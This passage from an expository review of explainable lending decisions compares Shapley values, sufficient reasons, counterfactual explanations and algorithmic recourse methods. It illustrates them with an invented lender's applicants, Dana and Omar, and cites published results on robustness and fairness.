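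In one of their examples, a system acts if a score reaches 1. The score is u + v + 10uw + 10vw, where each of the three features is 0 or 1. If all three are 1, the score is 22 and the Shapley values are 6 for u, 6 for v and 10 for w. Yet w, the highest-ranked feature, never affects the decision. If u or v is present, the score reaches 1 without w, and if both are absent, w adds nothing.

Ranking the features by their effect on the decision rather than on the score would correctly give w a value of zero. But Fernández-Loría and colleagues argue that even then the numbers don't show how the features combine. The invented lender illustrates this. Each feature's value can be calculated by counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, starting with an applicant who has no penalties, and averaging the feature's effect over the orders in which Dana's or Omar's penalties could be added.

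| Applicant | Shapley values for the refusal | Result of removing only the top feature |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | Cards 2/3, history 1/6, income 1/6 | Approved with 4 points |
| Omar | Default 2/3, cards 1/6, history 1/6 | Still refused with 5 points |

Dana and Omar each have one feature worth 2/3 and two worth 1/6, but removing the top feature alone is enough to reverse the rejection for Dana and not for Omar. A reader who saw only the weights couldn't tell the two cases apart.

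Fernández-Loría and colleagues therefore explain a decision by a set of features. Replacing all of them with preset values, such as the averages, must change the decision, and replacing only some of them must not. They give three such explanations for one refused loan: the loan amount was above average, the income was below average, or both ends of the applicant's credit score range were below average. Replacing the features in any one of these explanations would have changed the decision, which a ranking of the same features wouldn't show.

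### How changes and sufficient reasons determine each other

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, prove that counterfactuals and sufficient reasons are closely related. Call a set of features a minimal change if giving those features suitable new values can reverse the decision, while changing only some of them cannot. Each minimal change contains at least one feature from every subset-minimal sufficient reason, and dropping any feature from the change would leave at least one reason unrepresented. The same holds with reasons and changes swapped, so anyone with the full list of either can derive the full list of the other.

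| Applicant | Sufficient reasons | Minimal changes |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | B and C; B and D | B; C and D |
| Omar | A; B and C | A and B; A and C |

To prove this, first suppose a change leaves all the features of some sufficient reason as they were. That reason still guarantees the refusal, so a successful change must alter at least one feature in every reason. Now suppose a set of features includes at least one from every reason. The features outside the set then contain no complete reason, so they don't guarantee a refusal, and at least one approved application must share them. Changing the features in the set to match that application reverses the decision. Ignatiev and colleagues take the underlying mathematics from Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems.

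One item from a list is much less informative than the whole list. If the lender tells Dana that B and C guaranteed her refusal, she can infer that any successful change must involve her cards or her history, but not that changing her cards alone would be enough and changing her history alone would not. If the lender tells her only that lower card use would have led to approval, she can infer that every sufficient reason includes her cards, but not what else each one includes. She might learn more from a letter with one explanation of each kind than from a letter with two of the same kind.

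Counterfactuals aren't always shorter, either. Dana's smallest sufficient reason has two features and her smallest change has one, while for Omar it is the other way round. The two kinds of explanation can also differ greatly in number. Suppose a lender has ten pairs of warning signs and refuses anyone with at least one sign from every pair. An applicant with all 20 signs has 1,024 sufficient reasons, because each takes one sign from every pair, and the choice of sign in each pair is free. She has only ten minimal changes, each clearing both signs in one pair.

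For a decision tree, which decides by a branching series of tests, a computer can list all the minimal changes quickly. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves this for yes-or-no features. For each end point with the opposite decision, the computer lists the applicant's features that would have to change to reach it, then discards any list that contains a shorter one. No such shortcut exists for listing all the sufficient reasons. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) describes how researchers use the duality to list explanations for other models.

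Ignatiev and colleagues also report a strong correlation between the features in minimal changes and those that SHAP ranks highly, so the examples in which SHAP points to an irrelevant feature may be unusual. That still wouldn't help Omar, because his ranking puts the right feature first but doesn't show that he would have needed a second change.

A minimal change names the features to change but not their new values. "Card use" is a correct minimal change for Dana, but using 94% of her limits instead of 95% would have made no difference. She also needs to know the 70% threshold, which Wachter and colleagues' definition would give her because it requires the new values. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) goes further toward explaining why one outcome occurred and not another, by computing causes for both outcomes and comparing them. Its framework includes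 the smallest possible changes as a special case.

### What one counterfactual can hide

*Fair and Adequate Explanations* (Asher, Paul and Russell, 2020) describes two limits of counterfactuals. They are partial, because they leave out the unchanged facts on which the result also depends, and local, because they may hold only for the person who receives them. The explanation "If you had used 70% of your card limits or less, we would have approved the loan" has both limits. It is true of Dana only because she has no recent default, which it doesn't mention, and it would be false for Omar, who would still have 7 points.

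Leaving out factors keeps a counterfactual short, but it can also hide discrimination. In Asher and colleagues' example, a bank tells a woman with an income of €50,000 that she would have got the loan with €100,000. This can be true even if the bank would have given the loan to a man with the same income and an otherwise identical application, in which case she would not learn from the explanation that her sex affected the decision.

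If the model uses the applicant's sex directly, a sufficient reason that holds for all possible applicants would have exposed the bias. The bank couldn't have avoided this by choosing a different sufficient reason of that kind, according to Darwiche and Hirth's result on biased decisions. A reason guaranteed only for similar applicants might not have exposed the bias, because those applicants could all be the same sex.

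Wachter and colleagues accept that a counterfactual that leaves out a protected feature doesn't show that the feature was irrelevant. For example, in their law school network, the nearest counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, which revealed that the network's predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students didn't change race, so a white student would have seen no sign of this dependence. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which makes a hidden dependence easier to notice but doesn't rule one out unless the list is complete.

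Asher and colleagues still accept partial explanations, since complete ones may be too long to understand. They propose that an explanation should correct the mistaken belief that made the person ask, and should reveal any bias that might be unfair to them. The applicant in their example probably thought that €50,000 was enough, so the bank's answer corrects her belief, but it fails the second requirement because it conceals the bias. A bank has little reason to volunteer the more embarrassing counterfactual, so someone would need to enforce this standard.

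### Necessity and sufficiency as probabilities

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, try to put rules, rankings and counterfactuals into one framework. They measure a condition c, for an outcome y, by two probabilities:

sufficiency(c, y) = Pr( f(z) = y, given that z meets c )

necessity(c, y) = Pr( z meets c, given that f(z) = y )

The case z comes from a distribution that they call the context. Sufficiency is the same as the precision of a rule. Necessity is the share of all cases with the outcome that the condition accounts for. If all 16 combinations of the invented lender's four features are equally common, it refuses 11 of them, which gives these values:

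| Condition | Sufficiency for refusal | Necessity for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8/8 = 100% | 8/11 = 73% |
| B | 7/8 = 87.5% | 7/11 = 64% |
| B and C | 4/4 = 100% | 4/11 = 36% |
| A, or B and C, or B and D | 11/11 = 100% | 11/11 = 100% |

A recent default (A) scores higher than nearly full cards (B) on both measures. Yet removing B alone would have got Dana approved, and removing A alone would not have helped Omar. Both measures are probabilities over all possible applicants, while a counterfactual concerns a single applicant.

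Watson and colleagues can handle this by changing the context. For a counterfactual, z is an altered version of the applicant, and the method looks for the smallest change whose sufficiency for approval reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose the context contains every version of Dana or Omar with some, all or none of their penalties removed, all equally likely. The lender approves all of Dana's versions without B, but only 75% of Omar's versions without A, because it still refuses the one that keeps both B and C. With a threshold of 70%, the method would accept "no default" as an explanation for Omar, although that change alone would have left him at 5 points. An exact counterfactual therefore needs either a threshold of 100% or a context that keeps his other features fixed.

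Their algorithm, LENS, checks every combination of features and returns all the minimal ones that reach the threshold. They compared it with Anchors on 100 applicants from the German Credit data, requiring 90% sufficiency. LENS always reached the threshold, while Anchors missed it for 14% of applicants. On the same data, LENS's sets of one to nine features also preserved the model's decision more reliably than SHAP's top features did. This is unsurprising, since LENS selects its sets for this property, but it confirms that the most important features are often not the ones that come closest to guaranteeing the decision.

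Checking every combination of features quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Watson and colleagues regard this as a benefit, since people struggle with long explanations anyway, and suggest grouping detailed features into a few meaningful ones. A lender whose model uses six separate measures of late payment would then cite only "payment record", and the applicant would have to guess which of the six mattered.

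### Changing features to typical values

Wachter and colleagues compare Dana with an altered version of herself that would only just be approved. She could also be compared with a typical approved applicant. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, do this with the Sparse Explanation Value, or SEV. They choose a reference, such as a profile with the average value of each feature, and count how many values must be swapped between the applicant and the reference to change the decision. The count can run in either direction:

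- SEV-minus starts with the refused applicant and is the smallest number of features that must take the reference's values before the model approves.
- SEV-plus starts with the approved reference and is the smallest number of the applicant's values that turn it into a refusal.

Their example is a loan application with three features.

| Case | Housing | Loan amount | Education | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
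| Applicant | Rents | Over $10,000 | High school | High |
| Reference | Has a mortgage | $5,000 to $10,000 | Bachelor's degree | Low |
| Reference with the applicant's loan amount | Has a mortgage | Over $10,000 | Bachelor's degree | High |
| Applicant with the reference's housing and loan amount | Has a mortgage | $5,000 to $10,000 | High school | Low |

SEV-plus is 1, because the large loan alone turns the reference into a high risk. SEV-minus is 2, because no single swap makes the applicant a low risk. Swapping the loan amount and the education would also work. As with Omar, one feature is enough for the refusal, but removing it isn't enough for an approval.

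In this small example, the large loan leads to a high-risk prediction whatever the applicant's housing and education, so it is also a sufficient reason. In general, SEV-plus guarantees much less, because it keeps all the other features at the reference's values, whereas a sufficient reason must hold for every value they could take. The difference shows up when Dana is compared with three applicants whom the lender would approve.

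| Reference | Points | SEV-plus for Dana | SEV-minus for Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalties | 0 | 2 (B with C or D) | 1 (B) |
| Nearly full cards only | 3 | 1 (C or D) | 2 (C and D) |
| Short history and low income | 4 | 1 (B) | 1 (B) |

If the reference's only penalty is for nearly full cards, Dana's short history is enough to cause a refusal. But a short history is worth only 2 points, so it doesn't guarantee a refusal by itself. The SEV-plus explanation matches a sufficient reason only when the reference has no penalties, because that is the most favorable case for the applicant. SEV-plus is at most the size of the smallest sufficient reason and can be far smaller. SEV-minus is at least the size of the smallest minimal change, since any change that works must alter something in every sufficient reason.

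Sun, Chen and colleagues report that most ordinary models already have low sparse explanation values (SEVs). On HELOC, one swap usually turned the reference into a refusal, but getting a refused applicant approved took about three. They also retrained the models to reduce SEV-minus.

| Model (HELOC) | SEV-plus | SEV-minus | Accuracy | SEV-minus after retraining | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
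| Logistic regression | 1.28 | 2.76 | 71% | 1.14 | 68% |
| Neural network | 1.01 | 2.83 | 72% | 1.52 | 67% |
| Boosted trees | 1.00 | 3.58 | 73% | 1.84 | 69% |

The paper prints identical figures for the neural network and boosted trees on a hospital dataset, which must be a copying error. The figures probably belong to HELOC, since they fit the accuracy that other researchers get on it. Retraining made the explanations much shorter but lowered accuracy by three to five percentage points. Sun, Chen and colleagues call this loss negligible, which is too generous for models that were at most 73% accurate to begin with.

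The low SEV-plus values on HELOC don't mean that a single feature can guarantee the decision. Bassan and colleagues' smallest sufficient reasons for the same data contained about three to six features on average, even for a local guarantee. The SEV-plus values come from different models, so the comparison is rough. SEV-plus was also higher on intensive-care records, where it averaged between 4.3 and 5.3.

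A typical reference can prevent some strange counterfactuals. Sun, Chen and colleagues compared SEV-minus with DiCE, a method that generates varied counterfactuals, on a model that predicts whether people will commit another crime. For a 23-year-old man with one juvenile crime and two prior crimes, DiCE produced a counterfactual in which the model predicted no further crime if he had committed five juvenile crimes instead of one. SEV-minus produced one in which he had one prior crime instead of two. The SEV-minus explanation is more sensible, but the DiCE result was also true of the model and would be more useful to someone trying to show that the model was defective.

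### Closer and more credible references

A counterfactual explanation can change only a few features but change them by a large amount. *Improving Decision Sparsity* (Sun, Wang and Rudin, 2024) gives the example of a 21-year-old with a three-year credit history who learns that a 15-year history would have changed the decision. Only one feature differs, but the applicant would have had to start borrowing at age six. The paper therefore adds the goals of closeness, which requires the comparison to be near the applicant, and credibility, which requires the altered application to resemble those of people who get approved.

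The method measures an explanation's credibility by how common applications like the altered one are among the approved cases. If the altered application is too unusual, the method keeps replacing features with the reference's values until it reaches a more common combination. This makes the explanation more credible but also longer.

They also propose three ways to choose better references. The cluster version divides approved cases into groups and compares the applicant with the center of the nearest group. The flexible version moves a reference slightly further from the cut-off, so that fewer swaps may be needed. The tree version works only for decision trees and treats every end point with an approval as a possible reference. Here are their results for one HELOC applicant, with the changed values in bold:

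| Version | Outside risk estimate | Satisfactory accounts | Revolving balances, % of limit | Accounts never delinquent, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 69 | 10 | 117 | 90 |
| Single reference | **72.65** | **21.47** | **22.39** | 90 |
| Cluster | **81** | **26** | **12** | 90 |
| Flexible | **78** | 10 | **9** | 90 |
| Tree | 69 | 10 | 117 | **100** |

The four explanations have no feature in common. The cluster version is supposed to bring the reference closer to the applicant, and on average it did, but here the reference is further away on all three changed features. It may still be closer on the unchanged features. The tree version looks far simpler than the others partly because it explains a different model.

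Decision trees largely avoid the problem of choosing a reference. Every approving end point is a candidate, so the shortest explanation is also the smallest change that would reverse the decision, and it does not depend on an arbitrary average. Sun, Wang and Rudin also searched many trees of similar accuracy and found some with an average SEV-minus of 1.00, which means that a single change would have been enough to reverse each refusal. A lender could use such a tree to write very short counterfactuals. The sufficient reasons might still be long, because the feature that reverses a refusal may cause it only in combination with several others.

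## When can the applicant act on the explanation?

A change is actionable if the particular applicant can make it in the required direction without excessive expense or effort. The approved application closest to Dana's, by the distance measure in the last section, has a credit history ten months longer and an income $3,000 higher. Dana can't wait ten months if she needs the loan now, so the only approved application she might be able to match is the more distant one with lower card balances.

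### The cheapest allowed change

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, turned this idea into an optimization problem. Write x for the applicant's features, a for a change to them, and A(x) for the set of changes open to that applicant:

Minimize cost(a; x) such that f(x + a) = approval and a is in A(x).

Without the last condition, this would be an ordinary counterfactual search. The set A(x) rules out changes to immutable features, such as age. It also restricts features that can change in only one direction, since an applicant can gain a doctorate but can't lose one. Other conditions keep the values possible, for example by requiring the number of credit cards to be a whole number.

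For a linear model, a solver either finds the smallest allowed change or proves that there is none. This took less than a tenth of a second per person in the experiments. The proof matters because a search that fails to find a change may have missed one.

Suppose Dana's card limits total $10,000, so that she owes $9,500. Her history is a one-way feature that grows by one month per month.

| What Dana does | Points afterwards | Approved? |
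|---|---|---|
| Pays off $2,500 of her card debt | 4 | Yes |
| Gets a $3,000 raise | 5 | No |
| Waits ten months | 5 | No |
| Waits ten months and gets a $3,000 raise | 3 | Yes |

Which of the two successful options is cheaper depends on the cost function. Ustun and colleagues propose two, both based on percentiles. The first is the largest percentile shift in any feature, so a cost of 0.25 means that every successful change moves at least one feature by 25 percentiles or more. The second makes progress harder for people who are already near the top. With Q for the percentile of a feature value, each feature adds

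log( (1 − Q(old value)) / (1 − Q(new value)) ).

Moving from the 50th to the 55th percentile costs 0.11, and moving from the 90th to the 95th costs 0.69. (The paper prints the fraction inverted, which would give improvements a negative cost.) By default, both functions treat a given percentile shift as equally hard for every feature, though an expert can adjust the weights.

The advice is only as sensible as the list of allowed changes, A(x). In one experiment, Ustun and colleagues let every feature change except age and number of dependents, so the program could recommend missing a payment. Its options for a 28-year-old included using slightly more of the available credit and increasing the number of payments made 60 to 89 days late from zero to one.

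A model can also leave people with no way to reverse a refusal. On data about 30,000 credit card customers, Ustun and colleagues trained several versions of a model, each with a stronger penalty for using more features. The error rate barely changed, but the median score for how hard a refusal was to reverse rose from 0.20 to 0.39. Some people lost every route to approval because of a feature recording whether they had *ever* defaulted.

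The invented lender asks only about recent defaults. Suppose "recent" means within the last two years. In two years, Omar's default will no longer count and his credit history will no longer be short, so he will have 3 points and qualify even if his cards are nearly full. If the lender asked whether he had ever defaulted, it would always reject him.

### Features and actions

Applicants can change their income only indirectly. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that a person told to increase their income might ask for a raise, work more hours or change jobs, and that each of these can affect other features.

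Their example involves income and time in the current job. To put numbers on it, suppose a lender adds an applicant's income in thousands of dollars to twice their years in the job, and approves at 50. An applicant with $40,000 and three years has 46, so the lender tells him that $4,000 more in income would have been enough. He finds a job that pays $44,000, but his years in the job drop to zero, so his total falls to 44. If he had stayed another year and got a raise of only $2,000, he would have reached 50.

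The letter was accurate, but it didn't mention that his time in the job had to stay the same, and he may not have known that it counted. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own lists of options. They suggest also listing the features that must not change, or recommending slightly larger changes to leave a margin.

Dana could get below the card threshold by paying off $2,500. She could also open another card with a $3,600 limit and never use it, which would lower her card use from 95% to just under 70% while she still owed $9,500. The lender's formula treats the two the same, although only the first reduces her debt.

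This also helps to clarify conflicting advice that Chen and colleagues describe. The same person might see praise for keeping card use under 30%, with the comment "the lower the better", and a warning that having fewer than five open accounts makes for a "thin file". Opening another card and leaving it unused would lower the share of credit used and add an account. But it could also lower the average age of the accounts and add a credit inquiry, both of which are features in the HELOC data. Nobody could tell from the two messages alone whether opening a card would raise the score.

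The burden of a change also differs between people. Barocas and colleagues imagine an applicant who could qualify with either $5,000 more income or six more months in the job. If getting the raise would take six months of grueling work, waiting is the better choice. Someone who needs credit immediately and can move to a better-paid job might prefer the higher income. Scaling the features by how much they vary in the lender's data, as in the last section, doesn't account for these differences.

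*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) lists five plans for a mortgage applicant with an income of $92,000. Its formula gives all five almost the same effort, between 0.1586 and 0.1602, although one plan requires $6,980 more income and another requires $99,320 more. The second plan requires less improvement in the credit score, but few people would consider it about as easy as the first, since they would have to more than double their income. All five plans also require a co-borrower.

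Even a good counterfactual leaves out the steps the applicant would need to take to reach the outcome it describes. In *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021) compare this to a planning problem in which the person knows the starting point and the goal but has no plan. They propose adding specific actions to the explanation, such as paying off a car loan.

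An explanation may also direct the applicant toward the wrong goal. A lender sets the interest rate as well as deciding whether to approve the loan, and Barocas and colleagues note that the changes needed to get a high-interest loan may differ from those needed to get a low-interest one. An applicant who learns only how to get the high-interest loan may think it is the best she can get. The lender chooses which loan the explanation describes, and could choose the most profitable one.

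### When one change causes another

Karimi and colleagues address the side effects by adding a model of causes. According to Fang and colleagues' summary, they argue that a counterfactual tells people where they need to get to but not how to get there. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) explains the method using income and savings as an example. Someone who earns more will usually save more, so advice to increase both may require more change than necessary.

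Suppose a lender adds an applicant's income to twice their savings, both in thousands of dollars, and approves at 79. People's savings equal a quarter of their income plus a personal amount that doesn't depend on income. An applicant has an income of 40 and savings of 12, for a total of 64. The causal method tests a raise to 50 in three steps:

1. Find the personal amount. A quarter of 40 is 10, so it is 2.
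2. Set income to 50.
3. Recalculate savings, which become 12.5 + 2 = 14.5. The total is 50 + 29 = 79, so the lender approves.

A method that treats the features as independent would keep savings at 12 and set the required income at 55, which is $5,000 more than necessary. Raising her income also raises her savings, but the reverse is not true, so if she increased only her savings, she would need 19.5.

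The causal advice requires a smaller raise but is riskier. The "quarter of income" figure describes people in general, and this applicant might spend her whole raise on rent. She would then have 50 + 24 = 74 and be refused again, while the supposedly naive target of 55 would have been enough. Lenders also rarely know the true equations. Budde and colleagues could calculate exact causal advice only for a semi-synthetic dataset, because its creators had generated it from known equations.

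### Proving that no advice would work

For some applicants, no allowed action leads to approval, whichever explanation the lender sends. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, developed a test for this. An applicant's reachable set contains every version of the application that they could produce through allowed actions:

R(x) = { x + a : a is in A(x) }

The test runs the model on each member and gives one of three answers:

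- Yes, if the model approves at least one of them.
- No, if the set is complete and the model refuses them all.
- No verdict, if the set is incomplete and the model refuses every member found so far.

A solver builds the set by finding the smallest allowed change, adding the result to the set, excluding that change and repeating until no allowed changes remain. This works for features with a limited number of possible values. The rules can link features, so that two more years of account history also make the applicant two years older. The lender can then use the set to test any number of models.

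Here are the sets for Dana and Omar if they have to act now and can't wait for a default to expire or a history to lengthen.

| Reachable application | Points | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Dana, no change | 7 | Refused |
| Dana, card use at 70% or less | 4 | Approved |
| Dana, income of $30,000 or more | 5 | Refused |
| Dana, both changes | 2 | Approved |
| Omar, no change | 10 | Refused |
| Omar, card use at 70% or less | 7 | Refused |

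The answer is yes for Dana and no for Omar, although it would be yes for Omar if the set included waiting two years. Many refused applicants are in Omar's position. The lender refused at most 230 of its 1,000 past applicants, and 80 of those it refused had a recent default, so more than a third of them could do nothing that would help immediately.

An accurate model can create such dead ends without anyone intending it. Kothari and colleagues give an example with 150 people and two yes-or-no features: whether the person has applied before and whether they are 60 or older. Both can change only from no to yes. The most accurate model rejects only the 42 people for whom both are yes, and 15 of them repaid their loans. None of the 42 can change either feature, so each one's reachable set contains only their current application.

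Kothari and colleagues check whether an applicant can reverse a rejection using constraints that apply to everyone, such as that nobody gets younger. If no change within these constraints would lead to approval, the check shows that the applicant can't reverse the rejection. Finding such a change is weaker evidence that they can, because they may face other obstacles that the lender doesn't know about.

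### Which single feature could help?

US lenders usually send a short list of features without target values. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* proposes a way to choose features for such a list so that the applicant can use it. A feature's responsiveness score is the share of the possible changes to that feature alone that would lead to approval:

μ<sub>j</sub>(x) = Pr( f(x′) = approval ), where x′ is drawn at random from the versions of x reachable by changing feature j.

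In the paper's example, the model rejects a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. It would approve this person with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor always works, so it scores 1, and age scores 0.

Suppose Dana's card use can fall to any whole percentage from 94% down to zero. Of these 95 values, 71 are at or below the threshold, so card use scores 75%. Her history and income each score 0, because changing either one alone is not enough. One of the two methods in the commentary on US credit law would have had the lender list only her history and income.

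Feature-importance methods can fail even more badly. In one of the paper's examples, a boosted-tree model trained on the Give Me Some Credit dataset predicted that a person was a bad risk. None of the four features that SHAP ranked as most important could help this person reverse the decision. Some, such as age, were immutable, and changing the others, such as credit utilization, would not have altered the outcome. Only monthly income and having multiple credit lines could have helped. The paper calls such lists "reasons without recourse" and concludes from its lending experiments that standard industry practice can produce them. This is unsurprising, since SHAP takes no account of which features a person can change.

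The scores have their own weaknesses, including that they miss combinations of changes. If Dana couldn't pay down her cards, all her scores would be 0, although waiting ten months and getting a raise would together still work. The scores also depend on which changes count as possible. Suppose someone with an income of $27,000 needs $60,000 to be approved. If incomes up to $100,000 are possible, 55% of the possible raises are large enough. With a limit of $1 billion, which the paper mentions as an example of a loose upper limit, the share would exceed 99.9%, though the raise would be no easier to get.

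### Constraints that only the applicant knows

A lender could give better advice if it knew whether an applicant was ill, had a new baby or was planning to return to college. But Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in this, because advice that respects people's autonomy would require lenders to collect private information about them, and privacy is itself part of autonomy.

An alternative is to offer several routes and let the applicant choose. Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan (2026), in *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, start with a probability model of successful applicants and shift it toward applications that differ from the applicant's own by only a few small changes. They then hold constant the features that can't be changed, draw many samples, discard those that would still be rejected or that break known causal rules, group the rest and show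 one from each group. Everyone in their tests got at least one suggestion, but if the sampling had found none for someone, that would not have proved that no route existed.

Budde and colleagues would instead ask applicants in advance which features they can't change at all (hard constraints) and how they rank the others by difficulty (soft constraints). They tested hard constraints on the semi-synthetic loan data, in which the features that people in general can change are income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. They randomly limited each person to fewer of these and generated advice in two ways. An exhaustive search accepted only realistic results, meaning applications at least as common in the data as the person's current one. A faster neural network favored realistic results but didn't require them.

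| Features each person can change | Exhaustive search: people with valid advice | Neural network: people with valid advice | Neural network: people with realistic results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 99.9% | 89% |
| 3 | 80% | 99.5% | 69% |
| 2 | 54% | 99% | 48% |
| 1 | 22% | 84% | 26% |

With two features available, the exhaustive search finds no suggestion for almost half of the applicants. The neural network appears to do much better, but more than half of its suggestions lead to applications that are less common than the original ones, and some of those may be impossible in practice. On the real Give Me Some Credit data, where Budde and colleagues used only the neural network, valid advice fell from 88% to 75% when they randomly made some features unavailable to each person.

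Soft constraints did less damage. Without people's rankings of how hard each feature was to change, the neural network's recommendations included the hardest feature for 85% of people. Using the rankings cut this to between 3% and 4%. For the exhaustive search, the figure fell only from 61% to between 39% and 49%, so ranking a feature as hardest does not reliably protect someone who cannot change it at all.

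These preferences were simulated by random selection, but real applicants' constraints probably overlap, since someone who can't increase their income often can't increase their savings either. The general conclusion still seems safe, because removing options can never make valid advice easier to find. A lender that assumes everyone can change all four features will overestimate how many people it is helping.

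### Unequal effort

Two groups can have the same approval rate even though refused applicants in one group would have to change much more to be approved. Ustun and colleagues constructed an extreme case by training one model on 112,500 people from the Give Me Some Credit data and another on the same people minus the 14,380 under 35. Each model approved 10% of applicants. On the paper's measure of how hard it is to reverse a refusal, the median for young adults was 0.14 with the first model and 0.66 with the second. Lenders often have too little data on young people but seldom none, so the effect in practice is probably smaller.

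Fang and colleagues compared women and men in data on 9,195 US mortgages. The two groups repaid at almost the same rate (93.1% and 93.2%) and had similar credit scores. Even when the model approved both groups at nearly equal rates, the women it rejected were on average further from approval than the men it rejected. The size of this gap varied a lot between the five runs. The rejections are also hypothetical, because everyone in the data had received a mortgage. Only about 7% of these borrowers defaulted, but the model was wrong about 28% of the time, so most of the people it would have rejected did repay.

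Adding a penalty for unequal effort during training reduced the gap by more than 50% with little loss of accuracy. A causal version reduced it by more than 90%, but made worse predictions and raised the lender's expected losses. A smaller gap doesn't always help applicants. The average covers only people whom the model refuses, so refusing more people who fall just short lowers the average without making approval easier for anyone. Fang and colleagues think their first version may have tightened the standard for borderline applicants.

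Common methods for making predictions fairer don't reliably equalize the effort different groups need to gain approval. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (Cavus and Yardimci, 2026) tested three of these methods on five datasets. One method, which gives some training cases more weight, made approval rates more equal in most of the tests but raised the average gap in distance to approval from 0.0076 to 0.0121 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both gaps are small, and the measure counts a gap as zero when the disadvantaged group is closer to approval, so random variation alone would push the average above zero. Some groups were also very small, with as few as 14 people.

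More usefully, they found that an advice program that copies the most similar approved person in the data produced larger gaps in effort between groups than one that builds new combinations of features. This is probably because the data contains fewer approved people from some groups. An auditor could therefore blame a model for unequal effort that comes partly from the advice program.

None of these distances reflects what people can do. Budde and colleagues invented a racial label unrelated to the model or any feature. They then gave 90% of white applicants, but only 5% of the others, a profile in which they could usually change their income and savings. The remaining applicants could usually change only the loan's amount and duration. This alone created a difference between racial groups in how hard the advice was to follow, and an audit that assumed everyone had the same options would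 have missed it.

### When the true reason can't be changed

A reason the applicant can't change can still help him decide what to do. Suppose the lender mentions only features that applicants can change right away. Omar's letter could then name his nearly full cards but not his recent default, which guarantees his refusal by itself. He might spend months paying off his cards and be refused again. If the letter named the default, he would know to wait or to try another lender.

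A more serious objection, from Barocas and colleagues, is that an explanation that favors easy changes could make people believe that "their fate was determined by factors under their control" when the decision depended largely on race or another immutable characteristic. They argue that an explanation meant to justify the decision may need to name the very features that are hardest to change. Ustun and colleagues themselves state that the actions their method finds are not the principal reasons for a decision.

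Whether an applicant can act on an explanation is therefore a good test of the advice it gives, but not of the reasons. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* fails to separate the two when it suggests that lenders could withhold explanations from people who can do nothing to change their refusals, and notify developers or regulators instead. Notifying them is a good idea, but withholding the explanation would leave the applicants who have the fewest options with the least information, and a US lender would still owe them the principal reasons. No change to the letter could give these applicants a route to approval, but the lender could create one by replacing "ever defaulted" with "recently defaulted", as Ustun and colleagues suggest.

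## Will following the advice lead to approval?

Suppose the lender tells Dana that it would have approved her with card use of 70% or less. She spends six months paying off $2,500, which brings her down to 4 points, and applies again. The advice was correct when she received it, but it can still fail in three ways:

- **The lender updates its rule.** If it now refuses at 4 points instead of 5, it will refuse Dana again.
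- **Her circumstances change while the rule stays the same.** Her remaining debt of $7,000 is exactly 70% of her limits, so a $50 purchase brings the penalty back.
- **Many people follow the same advice.** Low card use may then stop being a good sign that someone will repay, and a model trained on the new records will give it less weight.

Barocas and colleagues list a model that is stable over time among the hidden assumptions behind both counterfactual explanations and principal reasons.

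### When the lender updates the model

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, measured how often replacing a model with an updated one invalidates advice based on the old one. They trained a model on one dataset and generated advice for the people it rejected. They then trained a second model of the same type on a changed dataset and counted how many applications it rejected even with the advised changes. The table shows the share rejected for five types of model, with advice generated by Wachter and colleagues' method, which finds the nearest application the model would approve.

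| Model | German Credit, after corrections to the data | Bail decisions, 1978 to 1980 | School students, Jordan to Kuwait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 4% | 98% | 66% |
| Random forest | 37% | 1% | 76% |
| Boosted trees | 24% | Under 1% | 57% |
| Support vector machine | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Large neural network | 0% | Under 1% | 30% |

No type of model gave reliable advice on all three datasets. Nearly all the advice for logistic regression failed on both sets of bail records, even though the model was at least 94% accurate on each. The student figures are uncertain because each country's data covered fewer than 130 people. Causal recourse, described in the previous section, also failed for 96% of people when the model was a random forest trained on German Credit.

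Advice is fragile because the usual methods look for the smallest change that leads to approval, so the changed application only just passes. Rawal and colleagues prove that advice that requires a smaller change is more likely to fail after an update. Their proof assumes that the distance to the current cut-off is the same, on average, for any two changes, so the smaller one ends up closer to it. In individual cases, the smaller change can be safer. By the distance measure used earlier, waiting ten months and getting a $3,000 raise is a smaller change for Dana than paying down her cards (0.5 against 1.25), and it leaves her with 3 points instead of 4.

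### Advice with a safety margin

Robust recourse is advice that works for every model in a set around the current one. In the notation of the last section, with M for that set, the problem is:

Minimize cost(a; x) such that g(x + a) = approval for every model g in M, and a is in A(x).

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, introduced a version that replaces the strict requirement with a penalty:

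min over x′, max over g in M: ℓ(g(x′), 1) + λc(x, x′)

The loss ℓ is large when model g would reject the changed application x′, and λ sets how much the applicant's cost c counts. The algorithm finds the model in the set for which the current advice works worst, adjusts the advice to suit that model, and repeats. In the experiments on real data, the set included models whose weights had changed by up to 0.1.

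For Dana, suppose an update can raise each penalty by up to 1 point and lower the cut-off by up to 1 point.

| What Dana does | Points now | Worst case if one number changes | Worst case if all of them change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays off $2,500 | 4 | Refused | Refused (6 points, cut-off 4) |
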